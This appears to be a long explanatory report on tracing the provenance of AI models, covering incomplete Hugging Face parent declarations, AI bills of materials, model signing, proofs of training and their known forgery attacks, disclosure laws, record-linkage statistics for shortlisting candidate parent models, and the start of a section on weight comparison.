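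A merge that lists only one parent looks like a fine-tune, although a word such as "merge" or "fusion" in its name, or a recipe in its card, may reveal the merge. A model that lists several parents can also be mistaken for a merge. Wei and colleagues classify Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as one because its record lists Google's SigLIP 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But SigLIP 2 is an image encoder and Qwen2.5 is a language model, so nobody could have averaged their weights. Nvidia used them as separate parts of one system.

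Dataset fields are even vaguer. Hugging Face asks for the name of the dataset's repository, without a version. A card that lists "wikipedia" does not identify which edition the developer used, and the dataset's owner may have changed its contents since then. Many names are also incomplete. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 distinct dataset references to a repository. The most frequently declared dataset in Laufer and colleagues' study is "imagefolder", a generic tool for loading a folder of images, which does not identify any data.

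### How the faults distort ecosystem statistics

Missing parent declarations also distort counts for the whole network. Wei and colleagues count 61,386 base models in their network, defining a base model as one with declared children and no declared parent. A fine-tune whose uploader left the parent field blank is therefore counted as a base model once someone declares it as another model's parent. The network also splits into 29,362 unconnected groups, some of which would join if uploaders declared the missing links.

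The choice of records can even reverse a finding. Wei and colleagues count more adapters (270,177) than fine-tunes (243,502), but Ajibode and colleagues count far more fine-tunes (101,595) than adapters (2,276). One likely reason is that Ajibode and colleagues kept only models with a config.json file, and adapters usually come with a different configuration file. Wei and colleagues' method may undercount fine-tunes, because a fine-tune can run without any mention of its parent, while an adapter's configuration normally names the base model it needs.

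Counting only one parent of a merged model also discards declared ancestry. Laufer and colleagues kept only the first-listed parent of each merge when they measured the shapes of family trees. TylorShine's card lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 first, so this rule would make the model DeepSeek's descendant and drop Rakuten from its ancestry, even though the uploader declared both.

A developer who presents a model as a national achievement has a reason to leave out a foreign parent. Omissions may therefore not be random, and may lower the counts for foreign models by a larger proportion than the counts for domestic ones. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reports a think tank's finding that nearly half of the models Korean developers released in 2026 had Chinese base models. If that count relies on declared parents, it may be too low. Suppose 400 derived models declare their parents and 200 of these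 parents are Chinese, or 50%. If another 100 models have Chinese parents that their developers conceal, the true share is 300 out of 500, or 60%.

Researchers can fill some gaps with statistical prediction. When Ajibode and colleagues predicted missing derivation types, they could trace 131,788 chains instead of 31,795, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern. Predicting missing licences raised the share of licence patterns with incompatible terms only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. However, they trained their program on models whose developers had supplied the information, so it may be wrong about models whose developers withheld it on purpose.

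## Bills of materials, signatures and training records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components that went into software or a model. Unlike a Hugging Face card, it has a standard format that works on any site. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in these lists too.

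The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since recommended minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that these supplement the general rules for software and cover models, datasets, performance indicators and infrastructure. A developer who follows the recommendations still has to choose a file format, and the two main ones are SPDX and CycloneDX.

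### Recording a parent model

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, treats models, datasets and software packages as elements and connects them with typed relationships. The *RelationshipType* list in version 3.0.1 includes trainedOn, which links a model to its training data, and descendantOf, which links a model to an earlier one. It has no type for fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. Because descendantOf covers distant ancestors as well as parents, two correct SPDX files for the same model can list different models as its source.

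An SPDX file for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could record both the Qwen model that supplied its initial weights and its distillation from R1. The model would be `descendantOf` the Qwen model and `trainedOn` a dataset of answers, and a third relationship, `generates`, would link R1 to that dataset. If the developer left out the dataset and wrote only that the model is `descendantOf` R1, readers would probably assume that it had inherited R1's weights.

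*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports 76 relationship types in the first release candidate for version 3.1, up from 59, and describes updated AI and dataset profiles. SPDX (2026) published that candidate for testing and warned that some features might change before the final release.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and is also an international standard. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which uses version 1.7, says to list earlier models under `pedigree.ancestors` and training data under `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets`. Under the guide, developers list an ancestor when they fine-tune, quantize or prune a model, convert it to another file format, or add an adapter. Each ancestor is a full entry with its own identifier and may have its own bill of materials, so a reader can follow the chain from one file to the next. The ancestors field takes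 a list, so it can also hold all the parents of a merged model.

The recommended identifier is a package URL, such as pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9…, where the characters after the @ specify a commit, an exact saved state of the repository. But the guide's example of a declared parent uses pkg:huggingface/meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with no commit. If Meta changed the files in that repository, the bill of materials would no longer identify the ones the developer had used. The example's heading also calls the child model a fine-tune for coding, while its description calls it a version optimised for a company's training software. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* has another sample, for a text-to-speech model, that gives the training dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT". Developers who copy these examples will produce valid files that don't identify the exact parent or dataset.

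Both formats accept a model with no declared parent. CycloneDX lets a developer mark a list of components as complete, but the guide uses this mark for the files in a repository, not for the model's ancestry. An empty ancestors field is therefore as ambiguous as a blank base-model tag on Hugging Face.

CycloneDX 2.0, scheduled for autumn 2026, is better suited to uncertain links. Each claim will include the technique and tool behind it, a confidence level, the location of the evidence, a timestamp and the party making it. The same file could then contain a developer's statement that it trained a model from scratch and an auditor's finding that the model probably derives from Qwen.

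### Recording where a dataset came from

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes Croissant, a format for describing datasets. Version 1.1 of the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends an existing web standard for provenance. The property prov:wasDerivedFrom links a dataset to its source, for example ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately corrupted images, to the original ImageNet. Another property, prov:wasAttributedTo, identifies the person or program responsible. Developers can attach this property to a whole dataset, a column or a single value.

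Such records could have revealed Llama's contribution to SmolLM3, which was trained on FineMath. The record for FineMath would list the classifier that selected its pages, the classifier's bill of materials would list the quality ratings used to train it, and the record for those ratings would list Llama-3-70B-Instruct as their source. If any of these three records were missing, an investigator could not follow the chain from SmolLM3 to Llama.

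Croissant also requires less guesswork than a card that lists only "wikipedia", because a dataset can have a version number and each file can have a checksum, a hash of its contents. For datasets that keep changing, MLCommons recommends leaving out the checksum of any file that will change again, so the newest data may have none. Checksums can also be wrong. The specification's opening example labels 32-character codes "sha256", but a SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a program that checked the real files against these codes would report a mismatch.

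Companies that buy and share data have developed a separate standard. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, wrote the first version, published in July 2024. Its fields record a dataset's issuer, origin and permitted uses, and one field gives the location of the records for any source datasets. The standards body OASIS then took over the work, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft for public review until 12 June 2026.

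| Format | Parent model | Source or training data | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0.1 | descendantOf | trainedOn | Version number; hash |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | pedigree.ancestors | modelCard.modelParameters.datasets | Package URL with commit; hash |
| Croissant 1.1 | None, but prov:wasAttributedTo can name a model that produced data | prov:wasDerivedFrom | Version number; SHA-256 checksum |

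### Hashes and signatures

Anyone can write a bill of materials for any model, so a reader needs to know who wrote it and which files it describes. A digital signature can establish both, using the files' hashes. The hash function SHA-256 turns the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, the code begins ef537f25. No publicly known method can practically produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

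Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
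3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and the program saves the result as a separate signature file.
4. A user who downloads the model computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or with Sigstore, a service that ties a temporary key to an account such as an email address. With Sigstore, the user has to specify whose signature they expect. Otherwise, an impostor could sign an altered copy under another identity, and the signature would still be valid. IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking that the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed a Granite model.

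A successful signature check shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not how the publisher made them. Rakuten could have signed Rakuten AI 3.0 at release, with Rakuten's own licence file and no mention of DeepSeek, and the signature would have passed every check.

If a developer includes a bill of materials among the signed files, the signature also covers the bill's list of parent models. This proves that the developer made the list and that nobody has changed it since. The list may still be wrong, or omit one of the models in a merge. But a signed false list can help an investigator, because the developer cannot easily blame it on someone who republished the model.

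Signatures can also help date models. Sigstore's public service records each signature and its time in a public log, which proves that the signed files existed by then. If two models are related and one was demonstrably finished before work on the other began, the later model cannot be the parent.

An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a file is a copy, and can also find the original by searching for the hash in a list of known models. But the method fails if the file has changed at all. The weights of Bin Adil and Aamir's 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B are nearly the same as the original's, yet the two files have unrelated hashes. Changing one bit of one weight gives a file a new hash, and so does converting the file to another format without changing any weights. Anyone can therefore hide a copy from a hash search with almost no effort.

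Computing a hash for each weight matrix, instead of for each file, would detect some partial copies. Naver kept its borrowed encoders frozen, so their matrices should have the same hashes as the originals if both models store the numbers the same way. A single training step on those matrices would change the hashes, and the investigator would then have to compare the weights directly.

### Checkpoints and logs

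To check whether a declared history is true, an auditor needs evidence from the training itself. Most developers already keep some, including logs of measurements such as the model's error at each step, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A model trained from scratch produces gibberish at its earliest checkpoints, whereas a fine-tune of someone else's model produces fluent text from the start. Training logs helped settle the accusation that Upstage had copied its Solar model.

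The main cost of keeping checkpoints is storage. A thousand checkpoints of a model with seven billion weights, at about 15 gigabytes each, take up 15 terabytes. An auditor who wants to resume training from a checkpoint also needs the optimizer's internal values, which usually make each checkpoint several times larger.

The main weakness of these records is that developers can fabricate them. A log is only a text file, and a developer who had copied a model could create a series of checkpoints that moves gradually from random numbers to the copied weights. Publishing a hash of each checkpoint during training prevents developers from inventing a history after a dispute begins, but doesn't stop those who planned the deception from the start.

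### Proofs of training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to test whether a series of checkpoints is genuine. The developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings and the order of the training data. A verifier chooses some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the k steps. The verifier accepts an interval if

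distance(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is the repeated result, W is the developer's next checkpoint and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these differences build up during training.

The scheme also covers the model's starting point. If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, the verifier tests whether the initial weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, so the proofs document the derivation chain.

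If training consists of 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 of them, the check takes about 1% of the original compute. If the verifier chooses intervals at random and 5% of all intervals are false, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If only 1% are false, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Jia and colleagues instead check the intervals with the largest changes in the weights, because a forger has to get from random initial weights to the copied model at some point in the record.

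Forgers can exploit the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes how someone with a stolen model can create fake checkpoints that are very close together, then alter the supposed training data slightly so that each repeated interval ends within δ of the next checkpoint. This takes less compute than honest training. Several of the scheme's inventors later helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which presents attacks that take less compute and concludes that a provably secure version would need advances in the theory of deep learning.

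One remedy is to make training exactly repeatable, which removes the need for a tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the developer compute at higher precision, round the results and record how to round the close cases. They obtained identical weights on different types of chip, but their largest model, GPT-2, had only 117 million parameters.

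*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a proof-of-training-data scheme for checking which data a developer used. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The developer also has to commit to the source of randomness in advance, which makes it harder to choose starting weights or a data order that suit a forgery.

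A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but this advantage soon fades. So besides repeating some intervals of training, the verifier checks whether checkpoints show the advantage on the data that the model had supposedly just seen. If one doesn't, the record is probably false. Together, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the verifier has to see the training data, which a developer may refuse to share, and could easily miss a small amount of undeclared data in an interval that wasn't repeated.

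A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million weights, although checking the finished proof took only 130 milliseconds. The method was far too slow for a seven-billion-weight language model, which is 700 times larger and trains for many thousands of steps.

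### Attested hardware

With attested hardware, the auditor relies on the chip maker instead of repeating the training. Some processors, including recent Nvidia chips for AI, can run a program in a protected mode and produce a signed report of what they ran. The training program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to the report. The report then shows which program ran and identifies, by hash, the base model and dataset it used and the weights it produced.

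The computing overhead is usually modest and comes mostly from encrypting data as it moves between chips. But a developer who trains on its own machines has physical access to the hardware meant to verify its claims. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept a protected server's memory traffic and extract the keys that sign its reports. An attacker with these keys could run AI programs on Nvidia chips without the protection described in the reports. An auditor can trust a report more if an independent cloud company controls the machines.

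A sound proof that covered every step from random weights to the finished model would rule out an undeclared base model, which neither a bill of materials nor a signature can do. It would not rule out an undeclared teacher model, because it would show that the developer trained on a certain text but not whether a person or another company's model wrote it.

### Records the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep or publish some of these records, but not to prove that they are true. Since 2 August 2025, providers that bring a new general-purpose model to the EU market have had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to do so.

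Under model dependencies in the European Commission's template for the summary, a provider that has modified another general-purpose model on the market has to name that model. In the section on synthetic data, the provider names any general-purpose models on the market that generated some of its own model's training data. If the provider answers honestly, the summary can therefore reveal both a weight link and a distillation link.

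The summary contains much less detail about the data themselves. Providers name the large public datasets they used, but can describe smaller ones in general terms. For web pages they collected, they list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and smaller companies can list even fewer. A publisher whose site is not listed cannot tell from the summary whether the provider used its pages.

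The Act's technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, compute and data sources in more detail. Providers give it to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk, but they still have to publish the training summary. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation form with fields for the models that the new model builds on and, where available, evidence of the new model's authenticity, such as a hash.

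California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers have to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
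- the approximate amount of data and when it was collected
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system performs, but doesn't require a developer to name the base model or the model that generated synthetic data. Cursor could therefore describe the data it used for Composer 2 under that law without mentioning Kimi. In the EU, Cursor would have to name Kimi K2.5 if Cursor counts as the provider of a general-purpose model and K2.5 is on the EU market.

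The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will require many manufacturers to produce bills of materials. It applies in full from 11 December 2027 (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). The bill of materials must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. A manufacturer might therefore be able to comply by listing the model in its product without naming that model's parent.

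## Matching records and shortlisting candidate parents

When no record names a model's parent, an investigator first has to decide which models to compare it with. Hugging Face holds too many models for anyone to download them all and compare their weights. Configuration files, tokenizers and names are much smaller than weights, so an investigator can check them for far more candidates. A single match is weak evidence that one model derives from another, but several matches together can reduce a long list of candidates to a handful.

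Statisticians face a similar problem, called record linkage, when they look for the same person in two files that share no identity number. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) showed the best way to combine many weak matches, and health researchers still use their model.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The method compares two records field by field. The result is a pattern, such as "tokenizer agrees, layer dimensions agree, name differs". Each possible pattern has two probabilities:

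- m, the probability of the pattern if the pair is truly linked
- u, the probability of the pattern if the pair is unrelated

For each pair, the investigator can declare a link, reject it, or send the pair to a person to check, which statisticians call clerical review. The false-link rate is the sum of u over the patterns that count as links. The missed-link rate is the sum of m over the patterns that lead to rejection. The investigator sets a limit on each rate and wants to send as few pairs as possible to review, because review is slow and expensive.

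Declaring a pattern a link uses up some of the false-link limit (its u) and settles some of the true pairs (its m). The investigator therefore gets the most out of that limit by starting with the patterns that have the highest m/u and stopping when the limit runs out. Rejecting a pattern uses up some of the missed-link limit (its m) and settles some of the unrelated pairs (its u), so the investigator starts with the lowest m/u. The patterns left in the middle go to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two limits sends fewer pairs there. The rule comes down to two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, m/u:

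- at or above the upper threshold: link
- between the thresholds: review
- at or below the lower threshold: reject

Estimating m and u for every pattern soon becomes impractical, since ten fields that either agree or differ produce 1,024 patterns. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assumed that the fields are independent of one another among linked pairs, and also among unrelated pairs. Each field then needs only its own m and u, the probabilities that it agrees for linked and for unrelated pairs, so ten fields need 20 numbers. The ratios for the separate fields multiply, or their logarithms add up:

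weight of the pair = log₂(ratio for field 1) + log₂(ratio for field 2) + …

The ratio for a field is m/u if the two records agree on it and (1 − m)/(1 − u) if they differ. Agreement normally adds to the weight and disagreement subtracts from it. A field missing from either record does not change the weight.

The investigator can also give each value of a field its own u. Two records that share a rare surname are more likely to belong to one person than two that share a common one. Similarly, sharing a vocabulary size found in one model in a thousand is much stronger evidence than sharing one found in one in ten.

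### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a deployed model has 1,000 candidate parents, exactly one of which is the true parent. The investigator compares three fields.

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Weight | Ratio if it differs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | +3.2 | 0.056 | −4.2 |
| Layer dimensions | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | +5.5 | 0.10 | −3.3 |
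| Name resembles | 0.60 | 0.005 | 120 | +6.9 | 0.40 | −1.3 |

One candidate agrees on all three fields. Its combined ratio is 9.5 × 45 × 120 = 51,300, or a weight of about 15.6. To turn this into a probability, the investigator also needs the base rate. Before any comparison, the odds that a given candidate is the parent are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives

51,300 ÷ 999 ≈ 51 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

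If the name does not match but the other two fields do, the combined ratio is only 172 and the probability is about 15%.

Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds don't depend on the base rate, because one limit applies to linked pairs and the other to unrelated pairs. But the probability that a particular link is true depends heavily on the base rate. If the candidates were all 61,386 base models in Wei and colleagues' network, the same three matches would give a probability of about 46%. If they were all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, it would be under 2%, because about 29 unrelated models would match on all three fields by chance. An investigator who reports 98% therefore has to justify limiting the list to 1,000 models and be sure that it includes the true parent.

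Suppose the investigator sets the upper threshold at a ratio of 1,000 and the lower one at 100. Candidates that agree on all three fields count as links, those that agree on two go to review, and the rest are rejected. This rule links 51% of true parents directly, sends 43% to review and misses 6%. It also sends two or three unrelated candidates to review for each deployed model, and makes about one false link for every 100 deployed models. Where to set the thresholds depends on how serious each kind of error is.

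### Fields that depend on one another

The 98% also depends on the fields being independent, and for AI models they often aren't. A developer who copies another model's dimensions may well use its tokenizer too, to stay compatible with the same software. Suppose that nine in ten unrelated models with the same dimensions also share the tokenizer. Once the dimensions match, a matching tokenizer then adds almost no evidence, because its ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, instead of 9.5. For the same three matches, the combined ratio falls from 51,300 to 5,700 and the probability from 98% to 85%. The chance of accusing the wrong developer rises from about one in 50 to about one in seven.

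The dependence affects review just as much. Under the first set of figures, about two unrelated candidates would match on tokenizer and dimensions but not on name. With the dependence, there would be about 18, and the probability that any one candidate with this pattern is the parent would fall from about 15% to about 2%.

Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* gives an example of the same problem with personal records. If two unrelated records happen to share a female given name, they will almost certainly agree on sex. Combining the two fields into one solves this. For models, the investigator would count how often tokenizer and dimensions agree together. In the model example, both agree for 85.5% of true pairs and 1.8% of unrelated ones, a ratio of 47.5. Multiplying this by the name's ratio of 120 gives the correct 5,700.

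Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would still work fairly well with dependent fields if the records contained enough identifying information, although the weights would no longer be real probabilities. In the example, the candidate that matches on every field still ranks first, so the dependence does little harm to a shortlist, but it matters much more if the investigator quotes the probability in an accusation.

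Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit compares models' configurations and then, if necessary, their weights. Its score leaves out tokenizers because many unrelated models share them. StableLM and Pythia, for example, both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but have no weights in common.

Cisco's account of how the program treats architecture is less consistent. Cisco says the program can confidently classify two models with identical architecture specifications as related without loading any weights, but also warns that a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them independently. OpenLLaMA shows that the warning is right. Cisco reports that the program correctly classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated, so the program must check more than architecture in at least some cases where the specifications match. An investigator should still treat a match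 on architecture alone as a reason to shortlist a model, not as a finding that the models are related.

### Blocking

Comparing every pair of records takes too long if there are enough of them, even when each record is small. In *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, Paixão, Harron and colleagues (2017) looked for Brazilian women who had caught dengue fever during a pregnancy that ended in stillbirth. Matching a file of dengue cases against a file of stillbirths gave 15 billion possible pairs for 2010 alone. They therefore compared only records from the same municipality, of which Brazil had 5,565, a method statisticians call blocking.

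Blocking rules out every pair of records from different blocks without comparing them. If a woman had moved to another municipality between her illness and the stillbirth, her records would not have been linked, even if her name and age matched perfectly. Paixão and colleagues chose municipality because officials recorded it reliably and few women were likely to have moved between the two records.

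In the worked example, blocking on layer dimensions would leave only about 20 of the 999 unrelated candidates, but it would also discard the true parent in 10% of cases. Because the thresholds would have rejected some of those parents anyway, the share of missed links would rise by less than 10 percentage points, from about 6% to about 12%.

Blocking by model dimensions would miss some kinds of parents more often than others. Pruning often changes these dimensions, so such blocks could exclude the parents of most pruned models. Meta's pruned Llama 3.2 models, for example, would not be in the same block as their parent.

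According to Fellegi, the ideal blocking field almost never differs between true pairs and also divides the records into many small groups. In the example, matching on the tokenizer keeps more true parents (95%) than matching on the dimensions, but it leaves about 100 unrelated candidates. The investigator could instead keep every candidate that matches on either field. Under the first set of figures, this would lose only 0.5% of true parents and leave about 118 unrelated candidates, still far fewer than 1,000.

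An investigator who blocks on a field must not count that field again as evidence. After blocking on dimensions, the odds for each remaining candidate are already about 1 to 22. Matches on tokenizer and name raise them to the same 51 to 1 as before. Multiplying by 45 again for the dimensions would give about 2,300 to 1, which is far too high.

### Estimating m and u

To estimate m, an investigator needs pairs known to be linked, and to estimate u, pairs known not to be. Declared parents provide the linked pairs. In the pairs that Ajibode and colleagues studied, a child's configuration file kept 98.2% of its parent's settings on average, counting only which settings were present and not their values. Unrelated models also share many settings, so this figure may be weaker evidence of a link than it looks. The researchers found 68 settings that occurred in every category of derived model, including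 basic ones like the number of layers. An investigator can't turn the 98.2% into a ratio without the same measurement for unrelated pairs.

Paixão and colleagues calculated m from pairs they had confirmed by hand and u from pairs of different women in the dengue file. They also gave separate weights to the five most common names, such as Maria and Souza. For comparison, they ran ReclinkIII, a program widely used in Brazil, with its default values of 0.9 and 0.1 for every field. Those defaults give a matching age as much weight as a matching name.

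The researchers' method found 123 of the 191 true links in their reference set and made 8 false links. ReclinkIII found 102 and made 23 false links. The two methods also compared names differently, so the defaults explain only part of the difference in results.

Estimating m from declared parents leaves out developers who don't declare them, and those are the developers an investigator most wants to catch. Someone who hides a model's parent will probably also choose a name that doesn't resemble the parent's. If only 5% of such developers kept a similar name, instead of 60%, a mismatched name would hardly count against a link. The probability for a candidate that matches only on tokenizer and dimensions would then be 29% instead of 15%, if those two fields were independent.

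### Measuring the errors

*A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to find out how often a linkage is wrong. The examples come from English hospital records, in which Harron and colleagues had linked babies to their mothers without using names or identity numbers.

One way is to run the method on a gold-standard sample, a set of records for which the true links are known. Fifteen maternity units had recorded the health service numbers of both mother and baby, so the researchers knew the true links for 72,817 babies. Their method found 98.7% of these links, and 99.1% of the links it made were correct. These units seem to have kept better records than the average hospital, so the method probably did somewhat worse elsewhere. A gold standard built from well-documented AI models would have the same bias.

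Investigators can also compare the records that were linked with those that weren't. Gestational age was missing for about 80% of the babies whose link to their mother the method missed, but for only 12% of those it linked correctly. This comparison only works if every record should have a match. Every baby has a mother, but a model trained from scratch has no parent, so the unlinked models will include some with no parent as well as some whose parent the method missed. Adapters always have a base model, so an investigator could compare linked and unlinked adapters to see which kinds of developer or model the method tends to miss.

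The third way is to change the threshold and see how the results change. When Harron and colleagues raised theirs from 20 to 45, the share of babies without a link rose from 0.4% to 10.7%, while the share of links that were false fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. With a stricter rule that accepted only exact matches on six fields, more than half of the babies had no link. In the remaining data, Black mothers appeared to have fewer delivery complications than White mothers, but there was no such difference in the gold standard data. The false difference arose because missed links were more common in some groups than in others.

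In the Brazilian study, a small change in the threshold had a much larger effect. Lowering ReclinkIII's threshold from 12 to 10 had these results:

| | Threshold 12 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Links made | 125 | 788 |
| True links | 102 | 114 |
| False links | 23 | 674 |
| Precision (share of links that are true) | 81.6% | 14.5% |

The lower threshold added 12 true links and 651 false ones, bringing the false links to 674. The false positive rate was still tiny, at one false link for every 31 million pairs, because there were about 21 billion possible pairs over the two years. When nearly all pairs are unrelated, almost any method will correctly reject more than 99% of them. For this reason, *Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) recommends reporting precision and the share of true links found.

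Clerical review was a better way to find more links than lowering the threshold. Paixão and colleagues read by hand the pairs that their own method had scored between 16 and 21. This added 37 true links and raised the share of true links found from 64% to 84%. They warn that this may not be feasible with larger files. For AI models, a reviewer can read each candidate's model card and repository history, then compare the weights of the few candidates that remain.

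Cisco's test of its program shows how a good result can mislead if true links are much rarer in practice than in the test. The program misclassified only four of 111 pairs of models, about half of which were related. All four errors seem to have been missed links, in which a developer had drastically shrunk the model or rebuilt its vocabulary. But even with no errors in 56 unrelated pairs, the program's false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The program can also search for a model's parent among the fingerprints of about 150 base models. At a 5% rate, that search would produce seven or eight false matches alongside at most a few true ones. If the parent isn't among those base models, every match will be wrong.

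Harron and colleagues mention another check, which is to run the method on records that can't have a match, such as men's records against a maternity file. An investigator could similarly search for the parents of models whose developers have documented training from random weights. Any parent the search found would be a false link.

### Predicting missing information

Many candidates have gaps in their records, which researchers have tried to fill automatically. Ajibode and colleagues' program, SemFin, predicts a model's licence, task, architecture family and required software library, and how its developer derived it. It bases these predictions on the names of the settings in the model's configuration file and the tags on its Hugging Face page. For each kind of information, it learns how settings and tags relate to the answer from models where that information is already recorded. For example,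 a setting called quantization_config.bits suggests that the model was quantized.

The researchers tested SemFin on 16,579 models that they had kept out of its training data:

| Missing information | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Architecture family | 97.7% |
| Software library | 94.5% |
| Task | 91.3% |
| Type of derivation | 83.2% |
| Licence | 74.2% |

An older method takes a majority vote among the nearest models in the declared family network. It got the derivation type right for only 56% of the models for which it returned an answer. For architecture family, it was slightly more accurate than SemFin when it returned an answer, because child models nearly always inherit their parent's architecture.

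The accuracy for derivation types needs some caution because the "correct" answers came mostly from keywords in tags and names, which nobody had checked one by one. Rare types are also harder to predict. In an earlier round of testing, one version of the program was right for 91% of all models, but its average accuracy across types was only 67%. The researchers then used SemFin to label 167,089 models with no stated type. If its error rate on these was the same as in the final test, about 28,000 labels are wrong.

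SemFin describes links that developers have already declared, so it can't find undeclared parents. It could still help with a shortlist, because the type of derivation affects which fields should match. If a model is probably a quantized copy, its parent should have the same dimensions, but if it is probably pruned, a difference in dimensions does little to rule out a candidate.

An investigator should not treat a predicted licence as an independent field when comparing records. SemFin predicts the licence partly from the configuration file, so an investigator who counted a match would be counting the same evidence twice.

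### Where models differ from people

Matching medical records means deciding whether two records belong to the same person. This was true even in the Brazilian study, which linked a mother's illness to the death of her child, because both files contained the mother's name and age and the researchers were looking for the same woman in each. A parent model and its child, however, are different models. Two models can also be siblings, or grandparent and grandchild, and a method that recognises only "linked" and "unrelated" can't tell these relationships apart.

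Suppose ten of the 999 other candidates in the worked example are siblings of the deployed model, all fine-tuned from the same parent, and each is as likely as the parent to match on all three fields. A candidate that matches on all three then has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the same family, but only a 9% probability of being the parent. The original 98% was wrong because the investigator had measured u on unrelated models, and siblings match far more often. Ajibode and colleagues point out that declared records can also make a sibling look like the parent if a developer copies the sibling's configuration file without updating it.

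Matching fields, such as tokenizers and dimensions, also don't show which of two models came first, so either could be the parent of the other. Upload dates may not show the order either, because a developer may upload a model long after training it.

Most differences between true matches in personal records are mistakes, such as a misspelt name, but differences between a model and its parent are usually deliberate and depend on how the developer modified the parent. A single m of 0.90 for layer dimensions averages over quantized copies, which almost always keep the parent's dimensions, and pruned models, which often don't. An investigator who suspects a particular kind of derivation should use an m for that kind.

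Distillation leaves no such trace, because a student's tokenizer, dimensions and name can all differ from its teacher's. Comparing these fields will not produce a useful shortlist of teachers. A merged model can have several true parents at once, so the candidates' probabilities do not have to add up to 100%, and a strong match with one parent is no reason to reject the others.

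## Testing for derivation by comparing weights

When an investigator has a short list of candidate parents and can download the weights of all the models, the next step is to compare the weights. The result doesn't depend on what anyone declared about the models' origins. The comparison can distinguish Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, even though they have the same dimensions, and can link a model to its parent after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

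### Why weights keep a trace of their origin

Software generates a model's random starting weights from a number called a seed. If two developers with different seeds each fill a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with random weights, the cosine similarity between the two matrices will almost always be within 0.001 of zero, because chance agreements and disagreements among the 16.8 million pairs of numbers nearly cancel out.

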